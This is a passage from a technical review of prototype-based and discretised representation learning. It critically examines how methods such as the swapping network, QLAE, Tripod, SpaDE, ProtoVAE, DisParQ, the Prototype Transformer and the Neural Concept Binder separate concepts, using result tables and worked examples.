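To score a code, they trained two probes to classify objects into 32 kinds, such as "large blue triangle". One probe was a decision tree with at most eight levels and the other was a logistic regression. The table gives the mean accuracy on held-out images, in per cent, and the standard deviation over the five runs.

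| Model | Told which factor is shared | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | no pairs | 88.98 ± 11.53 | 73.86 ± 18.07 |
| Ada-VAE | no | 63.39 ± 11.32 | 74.07 ± 6.40 |
| VAE with known factors | yes | 97.28 ± 5.32 | 97.88 ± 0.73 |
| Cat-VAE | yes | 74.79 ± 19.45 | 91.17 ± 13.13 |
| CSN | yes | 99.92 ± 0.05 | 99.87 ± 0.07 |
| iCSN, after corrections | yes, plus feedback | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |

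The CSN was the most accurate of the uncorrected models and the most consistent from run to run. But the VAE with known factors reached over 97 per cent accuracy without prototypes or swaps, so the pairs and the knowledge of what they share were enough for most of the accuracy. The remaining gap is two or three percentage points.

Differences in training could account for some of that gap. The supplement by Stammer and colleagues lists 8,000 epochs for the CSN and 2,000 for every baseline. The CSN's encoder and decoder also had residual connections, which are shortcuts past some layers that make deep networks easier to train. The description of the baselines does not mention these connections. The three continuous baselines also had to fit each image into three coordinates, so a single number had to represent four unordered colours in many shades.

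The Ada-VAE's result is another reason for caution. It did much worse with the decision tree than the β-VAE, which used no pairs, whereas Locatello and colleagues had found a clear advantage for pairs across thousands of models. The comparison used five runs and one setting for each method, so it is weak evidence of how well these methods can do.

### Removing one part at a time

Two further experiments by Stammer and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter:

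| Variant | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| CSN design, averaging instead of swapping | 68.84 ± 39.4 | 68.81 ± 39.4 |
| Cat-VAE, swapping instead of averaging | 60.85 ± 7.29 | 65.71 ± 10.66 |

In the first variant, the network averages the two lists φ for the shared factor before comparing the result with the slots. Its mean accuracy was about 69 per cent, with a standard deviation of 39.4. Accuracies can't exceed 100 per cent, so a spread this wide means that some runs did very well and others failed badly. For example, three runs at 100 per cent and two at 22 would have the same mean and a similar spread. Averaging can apparently work with prototypes, but not reliably.

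The pair of blue objects suggests one reason, though the experiment does not test it. Their scaled dot products average 2.2, 1.3 and 0, so at a low temperature both images get the first slot. The decoder then draws both at 0.7, which is right for the triangle but gives a squared error of 0.16 for the circle. The average error is 0.08, half the error after a swap, so averaging penalizes the network less for keeping the two shades separate.

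The second variant shows that swapping alone is not enough, since swapping made the Cat-VAE worse with both probes. Stammer and colleagues conclude that discretising by similarity to prototypes is better than discretising with categorical distributions. But a categorical distribution also comes from a softmax over a layer's outputs, so the two models differ less in how they pick a slot than their names suggest. They differ more in that the Cat-VAE adds random noise to its choices and is penalised for storing information.

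The temperature may matter most. The CSN's schedule started at 2, while the Cat-VAE's temperature was fixed at 0.1. Stammer and colleagues observed that a low temperature too early in training can lead to poor solutions in the CSN. The formula for the second softmax explains this. A small change in s_k changes Π_k by Π_k(1 − Π_k)/τ times as much. For the triangle's first slot in the example, this factor is 0.12 at τ = 2 but practically zero at τ = 0.01, so training could no longer move the triangle to another slot. The Cat-VAE's wide spread over five runs is consistent with the same problem. Separating this effect from that of the prototypes would require training the Cat-VAE with a falling temperature too.

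The two experiments support the claim that this network needs both its slots and its swaps to be reliable. They do not show that either is necessary in general, because the VAE with known factors had neither.

### Corrections by a simulated user

To inspect a slot, a user can check whether the images that the network groups under it share a concept, or have the decoder generate an image of what the slot represents. Stammer and colleagues took the user's role themselves. For every trained CSN, they looked at the code of one example of each of the 32 kinds of object and noted which slots each concept used most of the time and which it used rarely or never.

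They then continued training with an extra penalty on any use of the rare slots, equal to the mean squared difference between the slot's value and 0. In two runs where circles and pentagons had ended up in the same shape slot, they added a penalty that pulled an empty slot's value towards 1 for every pentagon in the training set. For both corrections, they first had to raise the temperature from 0.00001 to 0.0001 so that the codes could change. After these corrections, both probes scored 100 per cent in all five runs.

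The shared slot is hard to reconcile with the accuracy before the corrections. Half of the 32 kinds of object are circles or pentagons. If the code did not distinguish the two shapes, a probe would classify those objects correctly only half the time, and its total accuracy would be about 75 per cent. Two such runs out of five would lower the average to about 90 per cent, but the reported average was 99.92 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

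If these two runs are among the five in the table, as the description implies, the difference between circles and pentagons must have been somewhere else in the 18 numbers. Spare slots for size or colour could have held it. The probes would then have succeeded because shape information had leaked into a block for another factor, which is the opposite of what a high score should mean here. The paper doesn't discuss this, and other explanations are possible, such as a second shape slot that was active for only one of the two shapes.

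The simulated user also had better information than the training pairs provide, because Stammer and colleagues used the true labels to find all the pentagons. A real user could pick out the pentagons in a set of 32 pictures, but would have to go through thousands to give the same feedback. The model therefore reached its perfect final score using some full labels as well as weak supervision.

### Adding a half-circle and a spot

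The spare slots leave room for new concepts. Stammer and colleagues showed the trained networks a new shape, a half-circle, and specified which empty shape slot to use for it. To stop the networks from forgetting the old shapes, they mixed in earlier images and penalised any change in the codes for those images.

| Addition | Decision tree, before | Decision tree, after | Logistic regression, before | Logistic regression, after |
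|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-circle | 78.87 ± 1.31 | 98.30 ± 1.32 | 78.73 ± 1.22 | 98.28 ± 1.33 |
| Spot | 93.10 ± 4.46 | 99.85 ± 0.30 | 67.54 ± 9.07 | 98.29 ± 3.42 |

The first row is consistent with a network that treated every half-circle as one of the old shapes. If all five shapes were equally common, a probe on such a network could reach 80 per cent, close to the 78.87 observed. The feedback then gave the half-circle its own slot. As with the pentagons, this feedback amounts to labelling the half-circles.

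The second row concerns a new factor rather than a new value, namely whether an object has a white spot in the middle. About half of the objects had one. During the first round of training, a fourth read-out encoder passed its numbers to the decoder without comparing them with any slots, so it could store whatever the other three left out. In the second round, Stammer and colleagues froze the trained parts, replaced the fourth read-out encoder with one that had its own codebook, and trained this new encoder on new pairs that illustrated the presence or absence of a spot.

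The code already contained most of the information about spots before any feedback. The decision tree distinguished spotted from plain with 93.1 per cent accuracy at that stage, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The second round mainly changed the form of the information, which helped the logistic regression much more than the tree. The method also required someone to add the fourth read-out encoder before anyone knew that spots would matter. Without that encoder, training to reduce the reconstruction error would still have encouraged the network to represent spots to some extent, but only in slots meant for shape, size or colour.

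### What variance and accuracy establish together

Besides probe accuracy, Stammer and colleagues report one other measure, the variance of the code. For each factor j and each value k of that factor, they take all the images with that value and compute how much the factor's part of the code, z_j, varies among them. The measure is the average over all factors and values:

V = (1 / JK) Σ_j Σ_k Var(z_j, over images where factor j has value k)

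J is the number of factors and K is the number of values. If all blue objects have the same colour code, blue contributes 0. The CSN's variance was much lower than the baselines' and was almost zero after the corrections.

Each measure can detect a failure that the other misses. A network that gives every image the same code has zero variance, as Stammer and colleagues point out, but its probe accuracy is poor. The scrambled code, which stores the remainder of shape + colour in place of colour, has perfect probe accuracy because every kind of object still has its own code, but its variance is high because the last number differs between blue objects of different shapes.

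Zero variance and perfect accuracy together would be strong evidence of disentanglement. Zero variance means the colour part of the code depends only on the colour, and likewise for shape and size. Perfect accuracy means no two kinds of object have the same code, so the colour part must be different for every colour. *Enriching Disentanglement* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2023) defines modularity and informativeness in a way that matches this argument, since its informativeness requires only that different factor values always give different codes. A code with zero variance and perfect accuracy has both properties on the images tested.

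The corrected iCSN comes close to this, so its code can count as disentangled for the three listed factors. The argument doesn't extend to the uncorrected CSN, whose variance was low but not zero. Even with 99.92 per cent accuracy, its code could still contain leaks like the one the circles and pentagons suggest. D or InfoM would have measured this leakage directly. Stammer and colleagues had the labels for both but reported no standard disentanglement metric.

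Neither measure involves the decoder, so neither tests whether changing the colour slot changes only the colour in the decoded image. The experiments also don't withhold any combination of shape, size and colour from training, so they can't show how the network would encode a new combination.

### Comparing variances on different scales

Comparing variances with the baselines is weaker than the argument for the iCSN, because variance depends on the units of the code. Dividing every coordinate of a VAE's code by 10 reduces its variance to a hundredth without changing what the code represents. The CSN's and Cat-VAE's codes both contain numbers between 0 and 1, so they are on a similar scale. The other three baselines use the means of normal distributions, which can take any value.

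This can reverse a ranking. Suppose, for example, that 5 per cent of blue objects fall into a spare slot of a CSN. Among blue objects, two of the six colour numbers then have a variance of 0.0475 each, and the average over all six is about 0.016. Suppose also that a VAE's colour coordinate has a variance of 0.02 among blue objects and 1 over the whole data set. The CSN seems more consistent if we compare only the variances among blue objects. But its six colour numbers have an average variance of only about 0.126 over the whole data set, so its variance among blue objects is 13 per cent of the total, while the VAE's is 2 per cent. The formula also doesn't specify whether to add or average the variances of the six numbers. Adding them raises the CSN's figure to 0.095, and the VAE then seems more consistent even without rescaling.

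Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, had already avoided this problem in the FactorVAE score by rescaling the coordinates first. For discrete codes, they suggest Corrado Gini's definition of variance, which is based on how often two inputs have different values. In the example, this definition gives the same 13 per cent for the CSN.

Measures based on information avoid units. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) defines two properties similar to those that variance and accuracy measure. A part of the code is minimal for a factor if it contains no information about the input beyond that factor, and sufficient if it contains all the information about the factor. Suppose a CSN splits blue evenly between two slots and gives each of the other three colours one slot. Its colour part then holds 2.25 bits, of which 2 are about colour, so it is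 fully sufficient but 2/2.25 = 89 per cent minimal.

The measure can also depend on the order of the coordinates. The CSN and the VAEs with known factors have a designated part for colour, but the β-VAE and the Ada-VAE don't, so someone must first match their coordinates to the factors. The description of the measure does not mention this step. Without it, a β-VAE that separated the factors perfectly but in a different order would have a high variance.

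### One object, one value for each factor

The design assumes that every factor divides into separate values and that each object has exactly one value for each factor. A one-hot colour code can represent blue or red, but not an object with blue and red stripes, unless that combination has its own slot. A continuous factor such as position would have to fit into a few slots, so the decoder could draw only a few positions.

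Stammer and colleagues list several other limits. They assumed that the user's feedback is always correct. The reconstruction error may be too coarse a signal for concepts that affect only a few pixels, because getting them wrong adds little to the error. They tested the network only on the toy images, which are very simple. For more complex scenes, they expect to need further components that first extract the objects, an approach they pursue in their later Neural Concept Binder.

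## Whether matching to prototypes separates concepts

The swapping network of Stammer and colleagues learned from pairs with a known shared factor, and a VAE given the same information reached over 97 per cent accuracy without prototypes. Testing whether stored values themselves separate factors requires a network that has stored values but is trained without pairs or labels. In the best-studied networks of this kind, each coordinate of the code can take only about ten values.

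### What a grid rules out

Suppose two factors have four values each, numbered 0 to 3, and the code has two coordinates that can also take only four values each. The possible codes form a grid of 16 points, one for each combination of the factors. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, as in the proof about unlabelled data, gives coordinates proportional to the sum and the difference of the factors. The sum runs from 0 to 6 and the difference from −3 to 3, so each needs seven values. If they are rounded to four, some objects that differ get the same code, and the decoder cannot reconstruct them all correctly. The rotation therefore increases the reconstruction error here, although it would not in a continuous code.

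Other mixed codes fit the grid perfectly, including the scrambled code for the toy objects, which stores the remainder of shape + colour in place of colour. But the scrambled code needs a more complicated decoder. The colour depends on both the last number and the shape, so the decoder has to store 16 cases, instead of the four it needs for the separated code, where each value always stands for the same colour. The theoretical case for discretisation is therefore that allowing only a few values per coordinate excludes rotations, and a preference for simple decoders disfavours scrambling. Nobody has proved that the two together are enough to separate concepts.

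### Ten values per coordinate

Hsu and colleagues combined both parts in 2023 in their quantized-latent autoencoder (QLAE). Each coordinate has its own learned codebook of ten numbers. The encoder outputs a continuous number for each coordinate, and QLAE replaces it with the nearest codebook entry before passing it to the decoder, as in a VQ-VAE.

Rounding has no useful gradient, so the method copies the gradient from the rounded values directly to the encoder's outputs. Two additional loss terms with small weights pull the codebook values and the encoder's outputs towards each other.

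The stored values are single numbers, so they are prototypes only in a minimal sense. Their advantage over stored vectors is that many codes share each one. In the toy world, eight kinds of object share the value for blue, so if training moves that value, all eight codes move. With a separate vector for each of the 32 kinds, training could move the code for large blue triangles without moving the code for small blue circles. Sharing therefore favours a decoder that treats a value the same way wherever it occurs.

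The preference for simplicity comes from unusually strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Only weights that keep reducing the error stay large. Hsu and colleagues conjecture that the simplest mapping from a grid to the images will be close to the process that produced them.

The tests used four sets of images with six to nine known factors: coloured shapes in a room, a real robot arm, a simulated robot arm, and a scene under changing light and camera positions. Every model had twice as many coordinates as factors. The table gives averages over the four data sets. InfoM and D measure modularity, and InfoE measures explicitness. The averages in the last row come from the published scores for each data set.

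| Model | InfoM | InfoE | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| β-TCVAE, which penalises dependent coordinates | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| QLAE | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| QLAE, one codebook for all coordinates | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| QLAE without weight decay | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| VQ-VAE with weight decay | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.43 |

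The most informative comparison is with the ordinary autoencoder, which reached an InfoM of only 0.40 even when Hsu and colleagues tried several strengths of weight decay on it. Quantization without weight decay reached 0.63, and the two together reached 0.76. Quantization therefore accounts for more of the gain than weight decay does, though on its own it barely beats the β-VAE. InfoM uses different estimators for discrete and continuous codes, so these scores call for some caution. D uses the same procedure for both, and by that measure quantization accounts for an even larger share of the gain.

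QLAE's advantage varied by dataset. On the coloured shapes, it reached an InfoM of 0.95, compared with 0.72 for the best earlier method. On the real robot arm it reached 0.61, and on the scene with changing light it tied with the β-VAE at 0.71.

A shortage of codes cannot explain the result. For the coloured shapes, 12 coordinates with ten values each give 10¹² possible codes for 480,000 images, so the network could give every image its own code and still leave nearly all codes unused. Values are scarce only within each coordinate, and this scarcity is not the whole explanation, because the version with one shared codebook had equally few values per coordinate and did worse on three of the four data sets. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand why the method works as well as it does.

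All these scores are correlational, since they relate coordinates to known factors without changing either. Hsu and colleagues also changed one coordinate at a time and decoded the result. For the simulated robot arm, changing a coordinate usually changed one factor and sometimes two. This intervenes on the code, but they judged the decoded images by eye rather than scoring them.

### Twelve values or 144

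If few values per coordinate cause separation, allowing more should undo it. Hsu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Tripod*, ran this test. Their model uses a fixed grid instead of a learned one. It squeezes each encoder output into the range from −1 to 1 and rounds it to one of 12 evenly spaced values, so an output of 0.30 becomes 0.27. This removes the need to train the codebook, which leaves more room for two other constraints:

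- A penalty on dependence between the coordinates, similar to the one in the β-TCVAE.
- A penalty on the decoder when the effect of one coordinate depends on the value of another. Mathematically, it penalises the mixed second derivatives ∂²g/∂z_i∂z_j of the decoder g, relative to all its second derivatives.

The second penalty is directly relevant to the scrambled code, in which the effect of the last number depends on the shape. But the penalty cannot identify the true factors by itself, because they interact in images too. For example, turning an object blue changes different pixels for a triangle than for a circle.

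| Variant | InfoM | InfoE | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| QLAE | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Tripod | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Tripod without the decoder penalty | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Tripod without the independence penalty | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Tripod with 144 values per coordinate | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.51 |

Raising the number of values from 12 to 144 reduced the separation of factors more than removing either penalty did. InfoM fell below that of the β-TCVAE, which has a continuous code. Explicitness did not fall, so the factors were still easy to read from the whole code. Separation may have fallen partly because a single coordinate with 144 values can hold all 144 combinations of two factors with 12 values each.

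This is the strongest evidence for the premise. Hsu and colleagues intervened on the training method by changing the number of values and keeping the rest of the configuration the same. However, they had tuned the strengths of the two penalties for 12 values, and a model with 144 might need different strengths.

The results also rely on labels, although the methods are described as unsupervised. For every run, the researchers reported the saved version of the network with the highest InfoM, which can't be identified without knowing the factors. All the methods had this advantage, so it affects the comparison less than the absolute scores. QLAE scored 0.68 here and 0.76 in the earlier study, so the scores also depend on details of the set-up.

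Both studies used images in which every factor has discrete values and all combinations are equally common. The earlier paper warns that its method may fit these benchmarks too well because its codes are also discrete. Neither study shows how matching to prototypes performs when factors are correlated, for example when most triangles are blue.

### Position, angle and other continuous factors

A small codebook loses detail when a factor is continuous. If an object's horizontal position is spread evenly over a range, rounding it to ten equal steps loses 1 per cent of its variance, and six steps lose 2.8 per cent. This loss may be acceptable for describing a scene but not for guiding a robot's hand.

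A network can get around the limit by using several coordinates for one factor, much as two decimal digits can express a hundred positions. In the images of the real robot arm, each of the arm's two position factors has 40 values, and QLAE spread such factors over several ten-valued coordinates. The code can stay modular, but it becomes less compact and harder to edit, because a move of one position can change several coordinates, just as going from 19 to 20 changes both digits.

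Larger codebooks restore the detail but reduce separation. On the same robot images, going from 12 to 144 values raised Tripod's InfoE from 0.84 to 0.97 but lowered its InfoM from 0.64 to 0.43. InfoE plausibly rose because single coordinates could represent the arm's position more finely.

As with the toy objects, representing whole combinations would require even more prototypes: 1,600 for two positions with 40 values each, compared with 80 if each position has its own codebook.

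The loss is smaller if the network can mix neighbouring prototypes instead of choosing one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes this as treating concepts as points. The prototypes are landmarks along the curve or surface that a continuous concept forms in a network's activations, and every reconstruction lies between the landmarks. If the directions an object can face form a circle of radius 1 with eight evenly spaced landmarks, choosing the nearest landmark gives an error of up to 0.39. Mixing the two nearest in the best proportion reduces the largest error to 0.08. However, the code is then no longer a single index, so a person has to read two landmarks and their proportions.

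### Distances to prototypes in a sparse autoencoder

SpaDE, a sparse autoencoder that Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, introduced, mixes prototypes in this way. An ordinary sparse autoencoder computes each feature from a weighted sum of the activations x. SpaDE's encoder instead uses squared distances to stored vectors W_i, which the paper itself calls prototypes:

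z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − W_i‖²).

Sparsemax turns the scores into non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and, unlike softmax, sets many of them to exactly 0. With squared distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 and λ = 1, the features are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. With λ = 3 they are 1, 0 and 0, so a large λ makes the encoder select the nearest prototype.

Hindupur and colleagues argue that each kind of sparse autoencoder can find only concepts whose geometry suits it. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it cannot isolate a cluster surrounded by other clusters, whereas a feature based on distance can. In an experiment with two-dimensional clusters, they scored features by F1, which combines the share of a feature's activations that are correct with the share of the concept that it detects. For a cluster that no flat boundary could isolate, the ReLU features scored at most 0.5, while the best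 feature of SpaDE, a distance-based autoencoder, scored 1.

SpaDE's best features also reached a perfect score for parts of speech in a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, and for four of ten object classes in an image network. These tests are correlational. They compare activations with labels, check which features are active together and measure reconstruction error, but they do not change a feature to see what effect it has.

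The tests also use only mutually exclusive concepts, such as noun and verb, or tench and French horn. These are values of a single factor, so a good score shows only that SpaDE separates values within a factor. Separating different factors from each other could be harder because SpaDE uses distances in the full space of activations. If all 32 kinds of toy object formed their own clusters, a prototype in the middle of the large blue triangles would be active only for blue objects, but it would detect just one-eighth of them, giving an F1 score of 0.22 for blue. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that very sparse settings produce features for special cases. In the two-dimensional experiment, SpaDE split one cluster in two.

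### Prototypes for kinds of change

Patil, Evanusa and JaJa (2023), in *ProtoVAE*, used prototypes for a different purpose. Their code remains continuous, and a prototype stands for the kind of change that a coordinate produces, not for a value such as blue. Training works as follows:

1. A VAE encodes a batch of images.
2. For one image, the method replaces the value of coordinate k with the value from another image, and decodes both the original and the altered code.
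3. A second network maps this pair of pictures to a point. The average point over many pairs that differ in coordinate k is the prototype for k.
4. The second network then has to identify the altered coordinate in new pairs from the distances to the prototypes.
5. The VAE trains to make this easy, so that each coordinate produces a distinctive change.

The method weights the loss for each coordinate by how much information it carries, so unused coordinates do not affect the loss. Another part of the network predicts the size of the change, which encourages equal steps in the code to produce equal steps in the image. A discriminator keeps the altered codes similar to ordinary ones.

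ProtoVAE builds on FactorVAE, so the most relevant comparison is between these two. ProtoVAE raised the DCI score from 0.38 to 0.51 on simple flat shapes, from 0.47 to 0.84 on coloured shapes in a room, and from 0.30 to 0.38 on the real robot arm. Because ProtoVAE adds both prototypes and the prediction of step sizes, the comparison does not establish how much the prototypes contributed. Removing the discriminator lowered DCI only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.78.

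A change can be recognisable even if it involves more than one factor. In a code rotated by 45 degrees, one coordinate moves both factors in the same direction and the other moves them in opposite directions, and a network can learn to tell these two patterns apart. The preference for equal steps does not rule out such a code either, because a rotation preserves distances. Patil and colleagues found some codes that were rotated relative to the true factors.

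ProtoVAE's training intervenes on the code, but DCI is a correlational metric. The interventional FactorVAE score was less favourable on the flat shapes, at 0.70 against 0.74 for the original FactorVAE. ProtoVAE also had trouble separating shape there, because shape has three unordered values and equal steps do not suit it. On photographs of faces, it sometimes used one coordinate for half the head angles and another for the rest. These results lend little support to the claim that a few stored values separate concepts, especially since shape is the kind of factor for which concept prototypes should be useful.

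### Parts, attributes and unused prototypes

The most recent of these models, *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), applies prototypes to DINOv2, an image network already trained on unlabelled pictures, and leaves that network's weights unchanged. DisParQ stores 1,024 prototypes for parts of objects, such as a dog's nose or a wheel. For each image, it chooses at most 16 prototypes and assigns every location to the closest of these.

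A nose can be black or pink, so recording only the part's index would lose information. DisParQ averages the features over the part's region, subtracts the prototype (after scaling both to length 1), and replaces the difference with entries from that part's codebook. These entries form the part's attribute. A decoder then has to predict DINOv2's summary of the whole image from the parts, their locations and their attributes.

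The discrete description preserves nearly all the information needed for simple classification. On the thousand classes of ImageNet, a linear classifier reached 83.2 per cent accuracy from it and 83.4 per cent from DINOv2's own summary. DisParQ also beat earlier self-supervised methods on most measures in searches for the same part in other images. These measurements are observational, so they show that the prototypes match parts consistently but not what changing a part or an attribute would do.

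DisParQ separates what a part is from how it looks, but its parts do not share a vocabulary of attributes. If the toy shapes were its parts, triangles and circles would each have their own codebook, and "blue" would have a different index in each. An attribute can also mix colour with texture or viewpoint, since nothing in training ties an entry to one factor. DisParQ also relies on the features of DINOv2, which does not change, so it may be reorganising features that DINOv2 had already largely separated. This is still useful, since a person can inspect 16 parts more easily than a long list of continuous numbers.

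Training with 1,024 prototypes can also end up using only a few of them. Suppose one concept lies at 1 on a line and another at 2, and two prototypes start at 1.5 and 9. Both concepts are closer to the first prototype, which stays between them. The second never matches anything, so a rule that moves only matched prototypes leaves it at 9. The two concepts then share one index, even though there are enough prototypes for each to have its own.

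DisParQ counters this by adjusting the matching scores during training so that images in a batch use the prototypes more evenly. Strictly equal use would cause the opposite error when some concepts are more common than others. If 90 per cent of objects are blue and 10 per cent red, two equally used prototypes must split the blue objects, with one matching only blue objects and the other matching the remaining blue objects and all the red ones. Pardyl and colleagues only encourage balance, and they drop the adjustment once the model is in use.

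In a grid, by contrast, unused coordinates can be an advantage. Tripod had twice as many coordinates as it needed, and switching some off made its code more compact. Choosing the number of values is harder. *Tripod* suggests starting with too few and adding more until the reconstructions stop improving. This method needs no labels, but it assumes that the true factors are close to the most compact description of the images, and the paper did not test it.

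### Prototypes inside a language model

A language model gives the clearest opportunity to test a prototype by intervention, because one can disrupt it and read what the model then writes. Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, replaced self-attention, the part of a standard language model that moves information between words, with 32 prototypes in each layer. Each prototype P_k controls a channel. The share of word x_j that enters channel k is

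exp(x_j·P_k / τ) / Σ_i exp(x_j·P_i / τ),

where τ is a learned temperature. The channel keeps a running average of what has entered it, with less weight on older words, and later words read from the channels whose prototypes they resemble.

Yordanov and colleagues argue that averaging encourages channels to separate concepts. If one channel receives words about women and words about chemistry, its average mixes the two and predictions get worse. They found that prototypes came to represent concepts people can name, such as "woman", without labels for them. They describe these concepts as "partially disentangled". A word can enter several channels at once, and 32 channels must serve a vocabulary of 16,000 word pieces, so most channels will have to carry more than one meaning.

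Yordanov and colleagues report that they could edit the model's behaviour for a wide range of concepts by intervening on selected prototypes, with very little increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the model uses the prototypes. But perplexity is an average over all words, so it can hide side effects. If an edit severely damaged another concept and raised the average loss by 1 on the 1 per cent of words where that concept matters, overall perplexity would rise by only about 1 per cent. Showing that the prototypes separate concepts would require measuring the effect of edits on many other concepts individually, as Mueller and colleagues did for sparse autoencoders.

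The design also made the model worse at predicting text. In the largest comparison, its perplexity was 29.5, against 25.8 for a standard transformer with the same dimensions. In smaller models, the standard transformer improved steadily as the context grew from 256 to 2,048 word pieces, while the prototype model got worse from 1,024 to 2,048. Doubling the number of prototypes reduced its perplexity at 2,048 word pieces from 83.0 to 76.1, but doubling the width of the network reduced it to 70.2. Yordanov and colleagues conclude that the width of the channels limits the model more than the number of channels does.

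## Whether people can read and correct a concept through its prototypes

The case for prototypes also assumes that people can tell what a prototype stands for and can correct the model by acting on it. The Neural Concept Binder is the most complete attempt to make both possible. Wolfgang Stammer and co-workers built it after the swapping network, and it learns concepts from unlabelled images, without pairs (*Neural Concept Binder*, 2024).

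### Looking up the nearest stored example

The main tests use CLEVR, a standard set of computer-drawn scenes containing spheres, cubes and cylinders in eight colours, two sizes and two materials. Training has two stages:

1. An existing network called SysBinder learns to reconstruct the images. It gives each object its own code and splits that code into blocks, 16 of them for CLEVR. Ideally each block carries one factor, such as colour, but nobody tells the network which.
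2. A clustering method called HDBSCAN groups the objects' codes separately within each block and decides how many groups there are. For every group, the model stores the average code and several codes of actual objects, all under an index such as H5, which means group 5 of block H.

To describe a new object, the model finds the nearest stored code in each block and returns that code's index. This reduces a continuous code of 2,048 numbers to at most 16 indices. The store contains both prototypes and exemplars, as psychologists use the terms, which worked slightly better than storing averages alone.

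To test how much information the indices keep, the researchers trained decision trees to predict each object's shape, colour, size and material. The table gives the percentage accuracy on CLEVR, averaged over three trained models.

| Labelled codes | Continuous code | Neural Concept Binder | SysBinder, discretised with its own codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 79.11 | 88.57 | 49.79 |
| 50 | 93.25 | 94.67 | 61.67 |
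| 200 | 97.61 | 96.80 | 81.13 |
| 2,000 | 98.86 | 97.26 | 86.22 |

With 2,000 labelled codes, predictions from the indices are 1.6 percentage points less accurate than predictions from the continuous code, but with 20 they are 9.5 points more accurate. Locatello and colleagues had tested whether the VAEs of 2018 also reduced the number of labels needed, and did not find that they reliably did. Part of the gain may come from having fewer inputs, because a tree that can choose among 2,048 numbers will often find one that fits 20 examples by chance.

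The gain also depends on good clustering, so discretisation alone doesn't explain it. When the researchers replaced HDBSCAN with k-means, a simpler method, accuracy with 20 labels fell to 73.52 per cent, below that of the continuous code.

A user can inspect a concept in four ways:

- Look at examples, either from the store or among new images with the same index.
- Compare the examples of two concepts, to see why an object counts as H5 and not H1.
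- Replace one block of an object's code with a stored code, decode the result and see what changed.
- Check which concepts have similar codes. If two of them look very different to the user, the encoder may have learned that block badly.

Any picture of something blue also shows a shape and a size. Replacing a block helps isolate the colour, because if the block carries only colour, the new image should differ from the old one only in colour. In examples from a simpler version of CLEVR, one block had three groups for the three shapes and a fourth with no clear meaning. Another had two groups that both seemed to mean purple.

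A user could correct such a model by merging the two purple groups, deleting the unclear one, or adding codes for a missing concept. These corrections change only the store, so the encoder needs no further training.

### Sudokus with objects for digits

The researchers tested such corrections on Sudoku puzzles in which pictures of objects replace the digits. Each digit stands for a combination of properties, so every 1 might be a yellow sphere. A decision tree learns the digits from a few example pictures of each, reads the 51 filled cells, and passes the digits to an ordinary Sudoku solver. A single misread object can make the puzzle unsolvable. If the tree had an independent 1 per cent chance of misreading each object, it would get all 51 right only about 60 per cent of the time.

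The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved when all four properties matter.

| Source of the concepts | 1 example per digit | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Concept Binder, uncorrected | 0.0 | 12.4 | 26.6 | 38.2 |
| Corrected by GPT-4 | 1.1 | 16.2 | 21.8 | 27.8 |
| Corrected by a simulated human | 3.2 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 49.0 |
| Encoder trained with full labels | 54.9 | 70.0 | 73.9 | 77.7 |

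In an easier version, where only shape and colour matter, the uncorrected model solved 63 per cent with ten examples, while the encoder trained with labels solved 44 per cent. Corrections from the simulated human raised the model's result to 70 per cent, and corrections from GPT-4 lowered it to 62 per cent.

These are averages over three trained models whose results differed widely. The 49.0 per cent in the table has a standard deviation of 37 points. Corrections to the store could not make up for a bad encoder, and the figure rose to 72.7 per cent when the researchers left out models whose blocks were poor to begin with.

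The simulated human was a program that trained a decision tree on the objects' true properties and deleted the groups that were unimportant in the tree. Like the swapping network's simulated user, it had the true labels, and it never had to judge a picture. The experiment shows that deleting the right groups helps, but it didn't test whether a person would choose them.

The researchers showed GPT-4, a vision-language model, the example images in each group and asked it to describe them. They then deleted groups whose examples had no property in common and merged groups that shared a property. GPT-4 described objects inconsistently, which led the researchers to remove too many groups on CLEVR. Having fewer groups may still have helped when the tree had only one or three examples to learn from, but with five or ten the lost information did more harm.

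The merging rule may have made this worse. As described, it would merge a group of red cubes with a group of blue ones because they are all cubes, even if the block was meant to separate colours. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well a model could do this job today.

Another test used a classifier that recognised three classes of object from the indices. In the training images, all large cubes of one class were grey. The classifier reached 99.2 per cent accuracy on similar images but 79.3 per cent on images where those cubes could have any colour. Setting every index for grey to zero and retraining the classifier reduced the problem. This worked better than penalising the classifier for relying on grey, though the researchers tried both methods on only one trained model.

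To do this, someone has to find every index that stands for grey. In the printed explanation of a related classifier, grey appeared in four different blocks, and in one of them it shared a group with red objects. Removing that group would also remove some information about red.

### Similar to the network but not to a person

A prototype is readable only if the things that match it in the network also look alike to people. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that ProtoPNet, the part-prototype network, can match image parts that look different to people and fail to match parts that look alike. They tested it on the standard photographs of 200 bird species.

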